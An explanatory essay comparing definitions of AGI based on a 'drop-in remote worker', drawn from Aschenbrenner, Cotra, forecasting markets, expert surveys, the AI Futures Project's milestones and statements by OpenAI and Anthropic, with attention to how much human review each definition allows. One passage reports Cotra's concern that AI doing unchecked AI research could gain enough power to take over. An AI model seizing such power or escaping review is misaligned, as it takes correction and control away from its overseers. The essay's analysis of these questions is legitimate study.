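# Drop-in remote worker definitions of AGI and the autonomy they assume

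## What a drop-in remote worker is and where the idea came from

A drop-in remote worker is an AI that a company could onboard much like a new hire and leave to do a remote employee's job. Under several influential definitions, artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives when such a worker does, though people use the term for quite different levels of ability. The best-known description comes from *Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. Aschenbrenner imagined an agent (an AI system that takes a series of actions to reach a goal) that joins a company and is onboarded like a human recruit. It messages colleagues on Slack, uses the company's software and submits changes to the company's code. Given a big project, it works independently until the project is finished, doing the equivalent of weeks of human work.

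Aschenbrenner expected something like a drop-in remote worker by 2027. In his view, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when he wrote, already had most of the raw intelligence needed, roughly that of a bright high-school student. Fairly obvious handicaps held it back: it had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer, and mostly answered without thinking first. He called removing such handicaps "unhobbling" and counted it as a source of progress alongside larger training runs and better algorithms. His date depends on extrapolating all three trends for another four years. His list of handicaps is useful even to readers who doubt the extrapolation, because it spells out what a chatbot would need before anyone could treat it as a colleague.

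### What was missing in 2024

Aschenbrenner thought three advances would account for most of the progress towards a drop-in remote worker. One was solving what he called the "onboarding problem". He compared GPT-4 to a clever recruit five minutes into the job who has not yet read the company's documents or message history, spoken to the team or learned the code. A recruit like this is not much use at first but becomes quite useful within a month. He suggested that models able to take in very long texts could absorb the same background, and he thought this alone would make a large difference.

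Another was the ability to work on one problem for a long time. Language models produce text in tokens (words or fragments of words), including any reasoning they do before answering. To convert tokens into working time, Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week. GPT-4 could use a few hundred tokens coherently, which is equivalent to a few minutes of thought. Tens of thousands would correspond to half a workday, hundreds of thousands to a working week, and millions to several months. In 2024, a model that kept going for too long lost track of the problem or got stuck. He attributed this to the training data, because the internet contains very few complete records of how somebody reasoned through a month-long project. He proposed using a modest amount of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) to teach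 the model to plan, search among possible solutions and catch its own errors.

Aschenbrenner estimated the gain from letting a model think for months rather than minutes by borrowing a result from research on the board game Hex. In that research, a smaller model given about sixteen times more computation while playing could match a model that had taken ten times more computation to train. If office work behaved similarly, he reasoned, the gain would be about as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That assumption is very uncertain, because a game of Hex has a clear winner, while the quality of a month of office work is often hard to judge. Later evidence partly supports this doubt. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that by 2026 AI systems were often completing very large software engineering tasks, provided the results were easy to check.

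The last of the three advances was using a computer as a person does. Aschenbrenner compared ChatGPT to someone in a sealed box whom you can text, whereas a remote worker has to join video calls, look things up, write emails, read shared documents and operate whatever programs the firm uses. He thought this was the most straightforward of the three, though it would be fully useful only in combination with long stretches of work. He cited the coding agent Devin as an early glimpse of such a worker, but said he did not know how well it worked in practice. He also guessed that the finished worker would be so much easier for companies to adopt than earlier models that AI's economic value might jump when it appeared.

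### One good hire and every remote job

A few pages later Aschenbrenner made the much larger claim that the systems of 2027 would be able to automate "basically all cognitive jobs", by which he meant all the jobs that people could do remotely. This claim doesn't follow from the earlier one, though he wrote as if it did.

An AI software engineer that handled month-long projects well would match Leopold Aschenbrenner's description of the drop-in worker almost line by line. But its success would be little evidence that AI could handle insurance claims, tax advice, translation or the management of a sales team, where much of the relevant knowledge is in people's heads and the work can't be checked by running a program. Users of a prediction market based on his text, *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?*, ran into the same ambiguity. One asked whether the two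 predictions were the same, and another asked whether the worker had to be general-purpose or whether a software engineer would count.

Automating every remote job does not require a drop-in worker either. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) defines AGI as AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, and allows that it "could be many AI systems". A company could automate a whole department's work with specialised tools, none of which resembled a new colleague.

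Aschenbrenner used AGI in yet another sense, to mean a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. He complained that people were watering the term down until it meant a very good chatbot. He thought automating this one occupation was enough, because automated researchers would then clear whatever obstacles remained to automating everything else. Someone who doubts that automated AI research would speed progress so dramatically can accept the first milestone and still expect a long wait for the second. He also acknowledged that progress might stop earlier, at expert chatbots rather than expert coworkers, if training data ran short or the unhobbling went less far than he hoped.

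### Earlier versions of the idea

The remote-job test was already in use when Aschenbrenner wrote. In November 2023, the forum LessWrong published *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue among three people who had each spent hundreds of hours forecasting AI: Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI. The moderator asked them in what year AI systems would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their median answers, the points at which each thought the odds were even, were 4 years away for Kokotajlo (about 2027), 13 for Cotra (about 2036) and 40 for Erdil (about 2063).

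In this definition, "current" limits the jobs to those that existed in 2023, so new occupations don't change the threshold. "Fully remote" excludes jobs done only partly from home, such as that of a nurse who does paperwork there. "Able to replace" refers to what the systems could do, whether or not any employer has let them do it. The 99% figure allows for a few odd cases, but an AI that could do most remote jobs and failed at the hardest tenth would fall well short.

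Informed people differed by 36 years partly because they disagreed about long tasks. Balancing a broom gives feedback in under a second, while running a company gives it over months or years. One hypothesis was that AI would need far more computation to learn tasks with slow feedback. Kokotajlo thought a huge amount of training on short tasks would be enough if supplemented with comparatively few examples of tasks lasting a million seconds (about eleven and a half days). By 2023 Cotra held a similar view but still expected more trouble than he did. She argued that models were much worse than people at learning new skills from a handful of examples, and that they behaved erratically when they met unusual inputs. Neither problem seemed fatal to her, but she saw each as a reason to think the job would take longer than four years.

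Erdil objected for a different reason. He gave about a 50% chance that models which forecast AI from the growth of computing power had captured most of what mattered. He said that if he had been sure of them, his answer would have been close to Cotra's. His estimate of 40 years came from the other 50%, the possibility that the models were missing something important that nobody could yet identify. None of these estimates is a measurement, and Cotra and colleagues presented their probability curves as very rough. But unlike most arguments about AGI, this one was about a single, fairly precise question. As of December 2026, Kokotajlo's date is still about a year away.

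The moderator had taken the question from one of Cotra's slide decks, and one user of the prediction market likewise credited her, not Aschenbrenner, with the drop-in worker. The substance of the idea goes back to her earlier work. Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) forecast "transformative" AI. When Filan interviewed her about the report in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she explained that transformative AI would make the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubled about every two and a half years instead of every 25. To make that concrete, she described a "virtual human" that could do the range of things a person can do remotely, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly as the person.

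Defining the target as a virtual human let Cotra start from existing, very rough estimates of how much computation a human brain performs. Her central guess was that the first transformative model would need to be about ten times larger than the brain, since engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than evolution's. She did not expect anyone to build exactly a virtual human. She told Filan that one seemed "sufficient if not quite necessary" for the economic transformation, and that a model with gaps in its abilities might also bring it about. Later writers have often dropped this qualification. Cotra's version also specifies a price and a speed, which Aschenbrenner's description does not. The price matters because few firms would hire an AI that costs more than a human employee.

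### Tasks, jobs and who checks the work

Comparing these definitions requires distinguishing tasks from jobs. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* defines remote work as work that a person can do entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection. The analysis used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort the tasks in O*NET, a database of American occupations, and found that people could do about 34% of them remotely. This is a share of tasks rather than jobs, so it includes the reports a laboratory manager writes even though the rest of the job requires being in the laboratory. The distinction also matters when AI does the tasks, because a job includes deciding which tasks need doing, in what order, and what to do about those nobody wrote down. A system could therefore pass a test on each listed task and still be unable to do the job. Epoch AI's *How close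 is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, a "fundamentally flawed" way to anticipate when AI will be able to do people's jobs.

Work is automatable when an AI could do it, and automated when an AI does it in practice. The participants in the 2023 dialogue were forecasting when work would become automatable. Cotra said she had repeatedly overestimated how quickly impressive abilities in the laboratory would become useful products. The applications she had pictured for 2021 appeared in 2023. Another participant thought the delay reflected the time it takes to fix problems and find customers, and was not evidence that the systems lacked the ability. Aschenbrenner, though confident about 2027, expected that regulation and social choices could delay the use of AI in medicine and law. A forecast that remote jobs will be automatable by some date can therefore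 come true while most remote employees still have their jobs.

For the economic question, the most important distinction is between an autonomous worker and a checked assistant. An autonomous worker is an AI whose output people use without reviewing each piece. A checked assistant is an AI whose output a person reviews first, and corrects or redoes where necessary. When Aschenbrenner mentioned that GPT-4 helped him write code and revise drafts, he was describing a checked assistant, whereas his agent that disappears for weeks is an autonomous worker. The same model can be either, depending on whether its users check its output. In a later interview with Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Cotra described this choice as a dilemma for companies that use AI to do AI research. She said that checking everything slows the work, but not checking could give the systems enough power to take over.

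Definitions of AGI based on remote work tend to assume that an AI has the three qualities it needs to work unchecked: independence, reliability and self-correction. Independence is how little instruction, intervention and review a worker needs from other people. Reliability is the share of assigned work that the worker does acceptably, and how consistent that share is when the work is repeated. Aschenbrenner describes a highly independent agent but gives no figure for its reliability, so a reader cannot tell whether it should succeed at nine projects in ten or at half of them. Self-correction means noticing and fixing one's own mistakes before somebody else has to. It can make up for a good deal of unreliability, as the two forecasters with the shorter timelines agreed. Kokotajlo argued that AI agents could keep making errors as long as they noticed them and recovered often enough for the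 work to move forward. Cotra accepted that, and said the open question was whether it would take four years or longer.

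## What forecasting questions and surveys require

Most published dates for AGI come from forecasting sites, surveys and a handful of research groups, and they refer to different events. Forecasting sites define the event through resolution criteria, the written conditions for settling a question. One successful demonstration would satisfy some of these criteria, while others require that almost no remote work be left for people to do.

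### Metaculus and the model car

One of the best-known forecast dates for AGI comes from *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts into one estimate. About 1,900 people had contributed by early December 2026, when the estimate was 15 April 2030. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a copy of the question that reproduces the criteria in full. A single system has to do four things, each of which at least some people can do.

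The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to tell it from a human participant. Participants can exchange text, images and audio, and the judges are told to ask difficult questions and expose the impostor. The system must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from instructions written for people, using whatever robotic hands its builders provide. On a set of questions covering many fields, it must average 90% and score at least 75% in every field. It must also solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* preserves a February 2026 copy of the page that has only the 90% average. Without the 75% floor, a system could qualify with a serious gap in one subject.

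A single program must have all four abilities, and it should be able to explain its answers or report its progress on the car. This makes the question stricter than Davidson's definition of AGI, which a collection of specialised systems could meet.

The question is very lenient about reliability. Its criteria use the word "reliably" for the Turing test, but they accept a single demonstration if Metaculus's administrators think the test was well designed. A single demonstration is also enough for the car. People outside the developer don't necessarily have to see the system work, because the question can resolve on a direct demonstration, a confident and credible statement from the developers, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses, whichever comes first.

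The criteria don't include sustained work. The system never has to find out what a manager wants, keep a project going for weeks or correct its own earlier mistakes, so it could meet every condition and still be a very bad employee. The question also requires assembling small parts by hand, which no remote job does. An AI that had replaced every accountant and programmer would still fail without a sufficiently dexterous robot. By 2026 leading models had little trouble with written tests of knowledge and coding, so the resolution date probably depends mostly on the conversation and the car assembly. It could easily fall some years before or after the arrival of a drop-in remote worker.

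Some people think a system could meet the criteria without being AGI. The creator of the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* worried that a rigid model, unable to develop new abilities for itself, might meet them. The market stood at 76% in favour of "too weak", but only seven people had traded, so it is weak evidence of wider opinion.

Metaculus also has an easier version, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), which sets the standard at what a typical college-educated person can easily do, with a less demanding Turing test and no robotics. In late October 2025, the estimate was 17 October 2027 for this weaker system and June 2033 for the general system, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045 for the latter. At the same time, 332 forecasters gave a median of 32.8 months between the weaker system and superintelligence. Adding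 that to October 2027 gives July 2030 for superintelligence, three years before the general system, which is supposedly easier. Adding medians like this is crude, and different people answered each question, but the mismatch is still a reason not to combine dates from separate questions into one timeline.

The estimate for the general question has also moved back and forth. In early 2025 the Metaculus median was 4 April 2030. That autumn it was June 2033, more than three years later, and it was still at September 2032 in the copy that Longterm Wiki saved in mid-March 2026. By December it had returned to within eleven days of the early 2025 date. Forecasters may have changed their minds about office work, about robots, or about whether anyone would run the demonstrations, and the combined estimate does not separate these possibilities.

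### Markets that use the remote worker

Several Manifold users have written questions directly about remote workers. Anyone can create a market there, and its price serves as a rough probability. The creator usually decides how the market resolves, which matters a lot when the event is this hard to define.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, based his market *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* on Aschenbrenner's description. It resolves to yes if the public knows by 24 December 2027 that a company has created something roughly equivalent or more capable, even if the company uses it only internally. If Aschenbrenner says whether this has happened, Mowshowitz will accept his word. Otherwise, Mowshowitz will use his own judgment. The price was 61% in a copy of the market page from December 2024.

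The rules contain no success rate, price or list of occupations. One commenter pointed out that Aschenbrenner has a modest incentive to confirm his own prediction, and asked how much people would change their forecasts if Mowshowitz decided alone. Another user said theirs would drop from about 60% to about 50%. That is one person's guess, but it suggests that the choice of judge could matter as much as a year or two of technical progress.

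A further commenter doubted that the first such workers would be "drop-in", because he expected them to need far more feedback than a new employee. Companies, he thought, would have to write detailed files describing each role, with many example situations, and employ people to correct the files as mistakes appeared. An AI that needed all this might still count under Mowshowitz's rules, since "roughly" is imprecise, but the extra work would matter a great deal to an employer deciding whether to use it.

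Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, gave a 65% probability to nearly the same event by the end of 2027. They too count internal use. One of the passages they quote to show what they mean describes an agent that can "reason and plan and error-correct", so their version explicitly includes self-correction, but it doesn't specify how well the agent must do it. Their wording also doesn't require the abilities covered by two of their other forecasts, though most employers would expect them of a colleague. In those forecasts, both with deadlines a year later, they gave 80% to a major breakthrough by the end of 2028 in models that learn from mistakes and feedback over weeks, and 85% to AI hallucinations (confident false statements) being more or less solved by then.

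Daniel Reeves took a more economic approach in his Manifold market. He started it because AI kept acquiring abilities, such as explaining jokes, that he would once have thought required AGI. He also wanted to allow for AGI arriving without radically changing the world. His main condition is that it must "commonly make sense" to use an artificial worker instead of hiring a person. An AI that is slower and more expensive than a person does not qualify, but one that is slower and much cheaper might, as might one that is expensive but much faster. Reeves dropped the robotics requirement but still requires the AI to pass a long, expert Turing test. Passing is not enough by itself, because an AI might pass and then lose coherence after a couple of hours. The AI does not have to be on sale, though Reeves said he would lean toward disbelieving companies that merely announced one.

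Reeves's economic condition counts the cost of supervision but doesn't limit how much supervision an AI can need, since an employer comparing an AI with a recruit has to pay for checking either one's work. Suppose an AI costs a tenth of a salary and one employee can check the output of four AIs. Four AIs and their checker would then cost 1.4 salaries, compared with four salaries for four recruits. It would make sense for the employer to use the AIs even though a person reviewed everything they produced. Reeves might well refuse to call such an AI a drop-in worker, but his economic condition alone would not exclude it.

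Reeves asked people not to bet until the rules were clearer, and one commenter responded by posting six criteria that Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 had drafted:

- The AI completes tasks from a job description with little extra context, and people intervene only to give the initial instruction and a final review.
- It takes part in meetings, asks clarifying questions and reports its progress.
- It adapts to a company's terminology and processes from limited documentation.
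- It identifies gaps in its own knowledge and fills them.
- It uses ordinary workplace software with the usual permissions.
- It succeeds at 90% or more of its assigned tasks without needing more supervision than an average person in the same role.

At least one system would have to satisfy all six criteria across three common kinds of office work, such as customer support and data analysis. These criteria describe a job far better than a task involving a model car does, and they include a figure for reliability at work, which is rare in definitions of AGI. However, they don't define success on a task, and they cover filling gaps in knowledge but not noticing that yesterday's report was wrong. They also allow a final review, so an AI could qualify while working as an assistant, with a person checking every finished piece.

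The person who posted the list thought "minimal" context was a bit strong, since a good worker can ask for what it needs. Someone replied with a simpler test, whether bosses hiring for remote positions generally prefer AI to people, and said AI would probably pass it first against the cheapest and least skilled workers. One possible threshold was the median college-educated native speaker in a rich country.

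Nathan Young's Manifold market, *Will AI automate all remote jobs*, is by far the most demanding. It resolves to yes only if AI has fully automated every remote job that does not legally require a person by 1 January 2027. The systems must be commercially available and in use at scale, and no aspect of those jobs may still need a human worker. The price was 6% in July 2025, and with less than a month to go, the condition will plainly not be met. That is little evidence of whether AI could do most remote work, because the market would also resolve to no if AI could do every job but was not in use at scale, or if it did 98% of remote jobs without help.

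### Surveys and unaided machines

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others answered a question about the "full automation of labor", which arrives when unaided machines can do the same for every occupation. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and both concern "feasibility, not adoption".

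The survey did not explain "unaided," the strongest word about autonomy in any of these definitions. Read literally, it excludes any human help, but a respondent might still allow a manager to assign the work and review the result, as managers do for people. The machines must also do the work better than people, so a respondent would presumably expect them to be at least as reliable, although the survey gave no figure for reliability. The definition covers much more than remote work, including surgery and truck driving.

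Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averages gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in their 2022 survey, and at every occupation by 2116. They gave a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

The gap of almost seventy years is hard to defend, because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, and little of it would remain if machines could do every task better and more cheaply. Grace and colleagues called the result surprising and said they did not know the cause, but they suggested several possible explanations. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all labor, respondents had to consider four specific occupations and then name one that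 they thought would be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may have led them to give later dates.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, offers a simpler explanation for the gap, which is that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's wording formally excludes that requirement, but some respondents may still have imagined a world without jobs when they read "full automation of labor". If so, part of the gap comes from confusing work that can be automated with work that has been automated.

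A simpler change of wording also had a large effect. Some respondents gave the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, while others gave the probability that it would happen within a fixed number of years. For machines that outperform people at every task, the 50% date was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second. Many AI researchers evidently have no settled view on the timing, so the 2047 figure deserves little weight.

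It is also old. The review was still using the 2023 answers in April 2026. Grace's group ran another round in 2024, and in October 2025 she wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the results were coming soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more recent survey of a standing panel, conducted between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system can cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor and still qualify.

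This definition is much closer to remote work than the older survey's was, and it sets a high standard of quality. However, it doesn't specify who assigns the tasks or checks the work. The remaining tenth of the tasks could include deciding what needs doing and taking responsibility for the result, so a system might meet the definition and still need a person working with it in every office. The price condition also fits a remote worker poorly, because an AI that cost five times as much as an employee would have to be exceptionally fast or good before anyone hired it.

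The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave a median year of 2047 under the same condition. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century moves the experts' even-odds date to the late 2050s, by a rough interpolation.

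These panels may underestimate the pace of AI progress. They also forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, but on 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluator METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. These were fairly short-range forecasts, though, and underestimating progress on benchmarks does not prove that somebody is also underestimating progress towards automating whole occupations.

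Forecasts also depend heavily on who answers. In a 2025 forecasting exercise described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants' median forecast for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked people about their own jobs. More than half of Anthropic's staff thought that by 2030 AI could do 80% or more of what their jobs now involve, compared with only 5% of American workers. Anthropic's staff see more of the technology, but they also do work that suits it unusually well. Of these staff, 59% said that AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. An answer of 80% doesn't show whether the respondent would trust the AI's work without checking it.

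### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, mostly avoids the term AGI and forecasts a series of more precise milestones. An Automated Coder can replace the entire coding staff of a company building AGI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) places this milestone at the point where such a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is similarly reached when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

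These tests require a lot of independence, because the AI has to keep the work going without help from human coders or researchers. They don't require the company to lay anyone off. A firm that would rather lose its engineers than its AI might still keep both and have the engineers review the AI's code. An outsider could therefore see people checking AI output every day at a company that had already reached the milestone.

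The milestone nearest to a remote worker is Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a more precise definition. If the system were dropped into the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It needn't automate them all at once, since there might not be enough computing power, but it must be able to automate any 10% of them using half of the country's AI computing capacity.

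The 95% threshold is a little easier to meet than the 99% of remote jobs in the 2023 dialogue that Kokotajlo took part in. The three-month allowance matters more, because it permits extensive onboarding, including customised software and perhaps further training, that no ordinary employer could provide. After that, "fully automate" rules out human checking, and matching top experts implies a low rate of serious mistakes. No other definition here covers such a broad range of remote work and requires so much independence without depending on whether anyone has adopted the AI.

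The group's forecast timelines have shortened quickly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reports median dates for an Automated Coder of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland was very uncertain and gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), all the forecasters expect a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

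The main reason was a report from METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding progress up by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. They then extended the trend in several ways, which gave dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. The latest date came from employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them. They said they had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors, but thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

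This evidence is indirect for remote work in general, because it concerns the speed of research at one AI company and includes no observations of AI doing other remote work, such as running payroll or handling insurance claims. The forecast for TED-AI relies on automated researchers quickly producing systems that can do everything else, much as Aschenbrenner expected. In its 2025 description of its model, the group called the step from research ability to general ability "very rough". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought the shift was in the right direction but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than just a possibility.

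The agreement between this forecast and the earlier Metaculus date is less reassuring than it might look, because the two estimates are not independent. By December the Metaculus page listed the November update among the factors bringing its date forward.

### How much autonomy each definition demands

| Definition | Work the AI must do | How well or how often | Human help allowed | Latest estimate |
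|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, general AI system | Turing test, model car, knowledge and coding tests | One success is enough for the conversation and the car | Instructions only | 15 April 2030 |
| Mowshowitz's market and Ren and Khoja | Projects lasting weeks, as a remote employee | No figure | Onboarding and assignment of projects | 61% (December 2024) and 65% (December 2025) by the end of 2027 |
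| Reeves's market | Work for which employers would otherwise hire | Well enough to be worth using | No limit, but it adds to the cost | None |
| Six criteria posted to Reeves's market | Three kinds of office work | 90% of assigned tasks | A final review, and as much supervision as an average employee | None |
| Young's market | Every remote job that does not legally need a person | Well enough that no job needs human involvement | None | 6% by January 2027 (July 2025) |
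| Grace and colleagues | Every task, or every occupation, including physical ones | Better and more cheaply than people | None ("unaided") | 2047 for tasks, 2116 for occupations |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a 90th-percentile professional | Not specified | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | All research at an AI company | Better than the best human team working without AI | None needed | Likely in 2027 |
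| TED-AI | 95% of remote jobs in the United States | At least as well as top experts | Three months' preparation, then none | 35–65% before 2028 |

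## How AI companies define the milestone

An AI company's definition of AGI may end up in a contract or a safety policy, whereas forecasters can use whatever definition suits them. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written several definitions, which vary widely in how much autonomy they require. Their broad statements of ambition describe an autonomous worker, while definitions tied to something the company has to deliver soon usually leave a person in charge.

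### OpenAI's Charter and five levels

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". A system would hardly be highly autonomous if a person had to check everything it produced, so an assistant that needs such checking doesn't qualify. But "highly" is weaker than "fully", and the Charter gives no figure for reliability or limit on supervision. A system that occasionally referred a decision to a manager could presumably still qualify.

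The Charter's definition also covers much more than remote jobs. Epoch AI counts about a third of all tasks as remote, so an AI that did only those, even perfectly, would fall well short of "most" work. The Charter doesn't specify a measure, though, and counting by wages might give a different answer because office work tends to pay better. A drop-in remote worker could therefore arrive some time before AGI as OpenAI defines it.

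Using this definition, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, which is hard to judge without agreeing on what counts as success. More recently the company has been vaguer. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeats the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but doesn't define AGI, and he mentions autonomy only in reference to OpenAI's users.

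In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a scale with five levels: chatbots; reasoners, which solve problems about as well as a person with a doctorate; agents, which can act for a user over several days; innovators, which help with invention; and organizations, which do the work of a whole organization. A higher level on this scale doesn't always require more autonomy. Acting for days takes a lot of independence, whereas an AI that helps scientists invent could be an assistant whose work people check. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" avoids this problem by rating autonomy separately from ability.

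### The agreements with Microsoft

The Charter's definition was too loose to settle a commercial dispute. Microsoft's original licence covered only OpenAI's pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board was to decide when AGI had arrived. According to press reports in December 2024, a 2023 agreement between the companies defined AGI financially, as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit.

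Profit is easier to audit than autonomy, but it is a poor guide to how autonomous a system is. A billion users who each brought in $100 of profit would be enough to reach the profit milestone, even if they all checked everything the AI wrote. Conversely, competition might push the price of an autonomous worker down to little more than its running costs, leaving its developer with only a modest profit from a very capable system.

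In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They didn't publish criteria for the panel, so outsiders could not tell whether an assistant whose work a person checks would qualify as AGI. Under an April 2026 amendment, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a cap, regardless of technological progress, so declaring AGI would no longer change what OpenAI owes.

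### Amodei's smart employee

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, with access to everything a person working virtually would have, such as video, a keyboard and the internet. It can autonomously complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks, "in the way a smart employee would, asking for clarification as necessary". It has no body but can control robots or laboratory equipment through a computer.

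Amodei's worker is much like Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker but far more capable. Unusually, Amodei makes asking questions part of the job, so his worker can depend on other people for information and still be autonomous. He doesn't specify who, if anyone, reviews the finished work.

People could check all the work of a single copy of the AI, but he imagined millions of copies, each working roughly ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. Checking everything would be impractical at that scale. One million copies at ten times human speed would do the work of ten million people. If checking the work took a tenth as long as a person would need to do it, it would occupy a million full-time reviewers.

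Anthropic has also used a more modest term, "virtual collaborator". In January 2025, Amodei described this as an agent that uses a computer as an office worker does, writes and tests code, talks to colleagues through Slack and shared documents, and checks in from time to time. When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models that May, it called them a large step towards one. Occasional check-ins involve much less oversight than approving every piece of work, so the description suggests an autonomous worker with an attentive manager. But Anthropic didn't specify what the collaborator needs a person's approval to do, and the term would fit almost as well for an assistant whose work a person always checks.

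### OpenAI's intern and researcher

The goals for which OpenAI has set dates concern AI research. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted on a livestream in October 2025 that AI systems would be able to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) described the later system as "fully automated" and able to handle entire research projects autonomously.

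On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had its intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An assistant whose work is checked by a person would meet this definition, because someone else defines the task and the definition lets that person step in halfway through or redo part of the result. Over the preceding six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

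According to the announcement, the research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People still decide what needs doing, and several agents take on bounded pieces of it. An agent can also spend hours on something a person would have finished quickly or not attempted.

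The goal for 2028 now sounds less autonomous than before. OpenAI's September post describes "an automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision", without the word "fully". The change may not mean much, because "fully automated" was Harvey's summary, and supervision could be anything from approving every experiment to reading a monthly report. Fortune (2026) described a system that could set its own research questions, which would make it much more independent than the intern. In *Built for broad benefit*, however, OpenAI expects people to keep "deciding what is worth doing" in the long term. These descriptions are compatible if people choose the broad priorities and the AI chooses questions within them, roughly as an academic does within the terms of a grant. By most standards, such a system would be an autonomous worker even with a supervisor.

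### OpenAI's safety thresholds

Both companies also define levels of automated research for safety purposes. AI that speeds up AI research could bring dangerous abilities before anyone is ready for them, so each company has tried to name a point at which it needs stronger safeguards.

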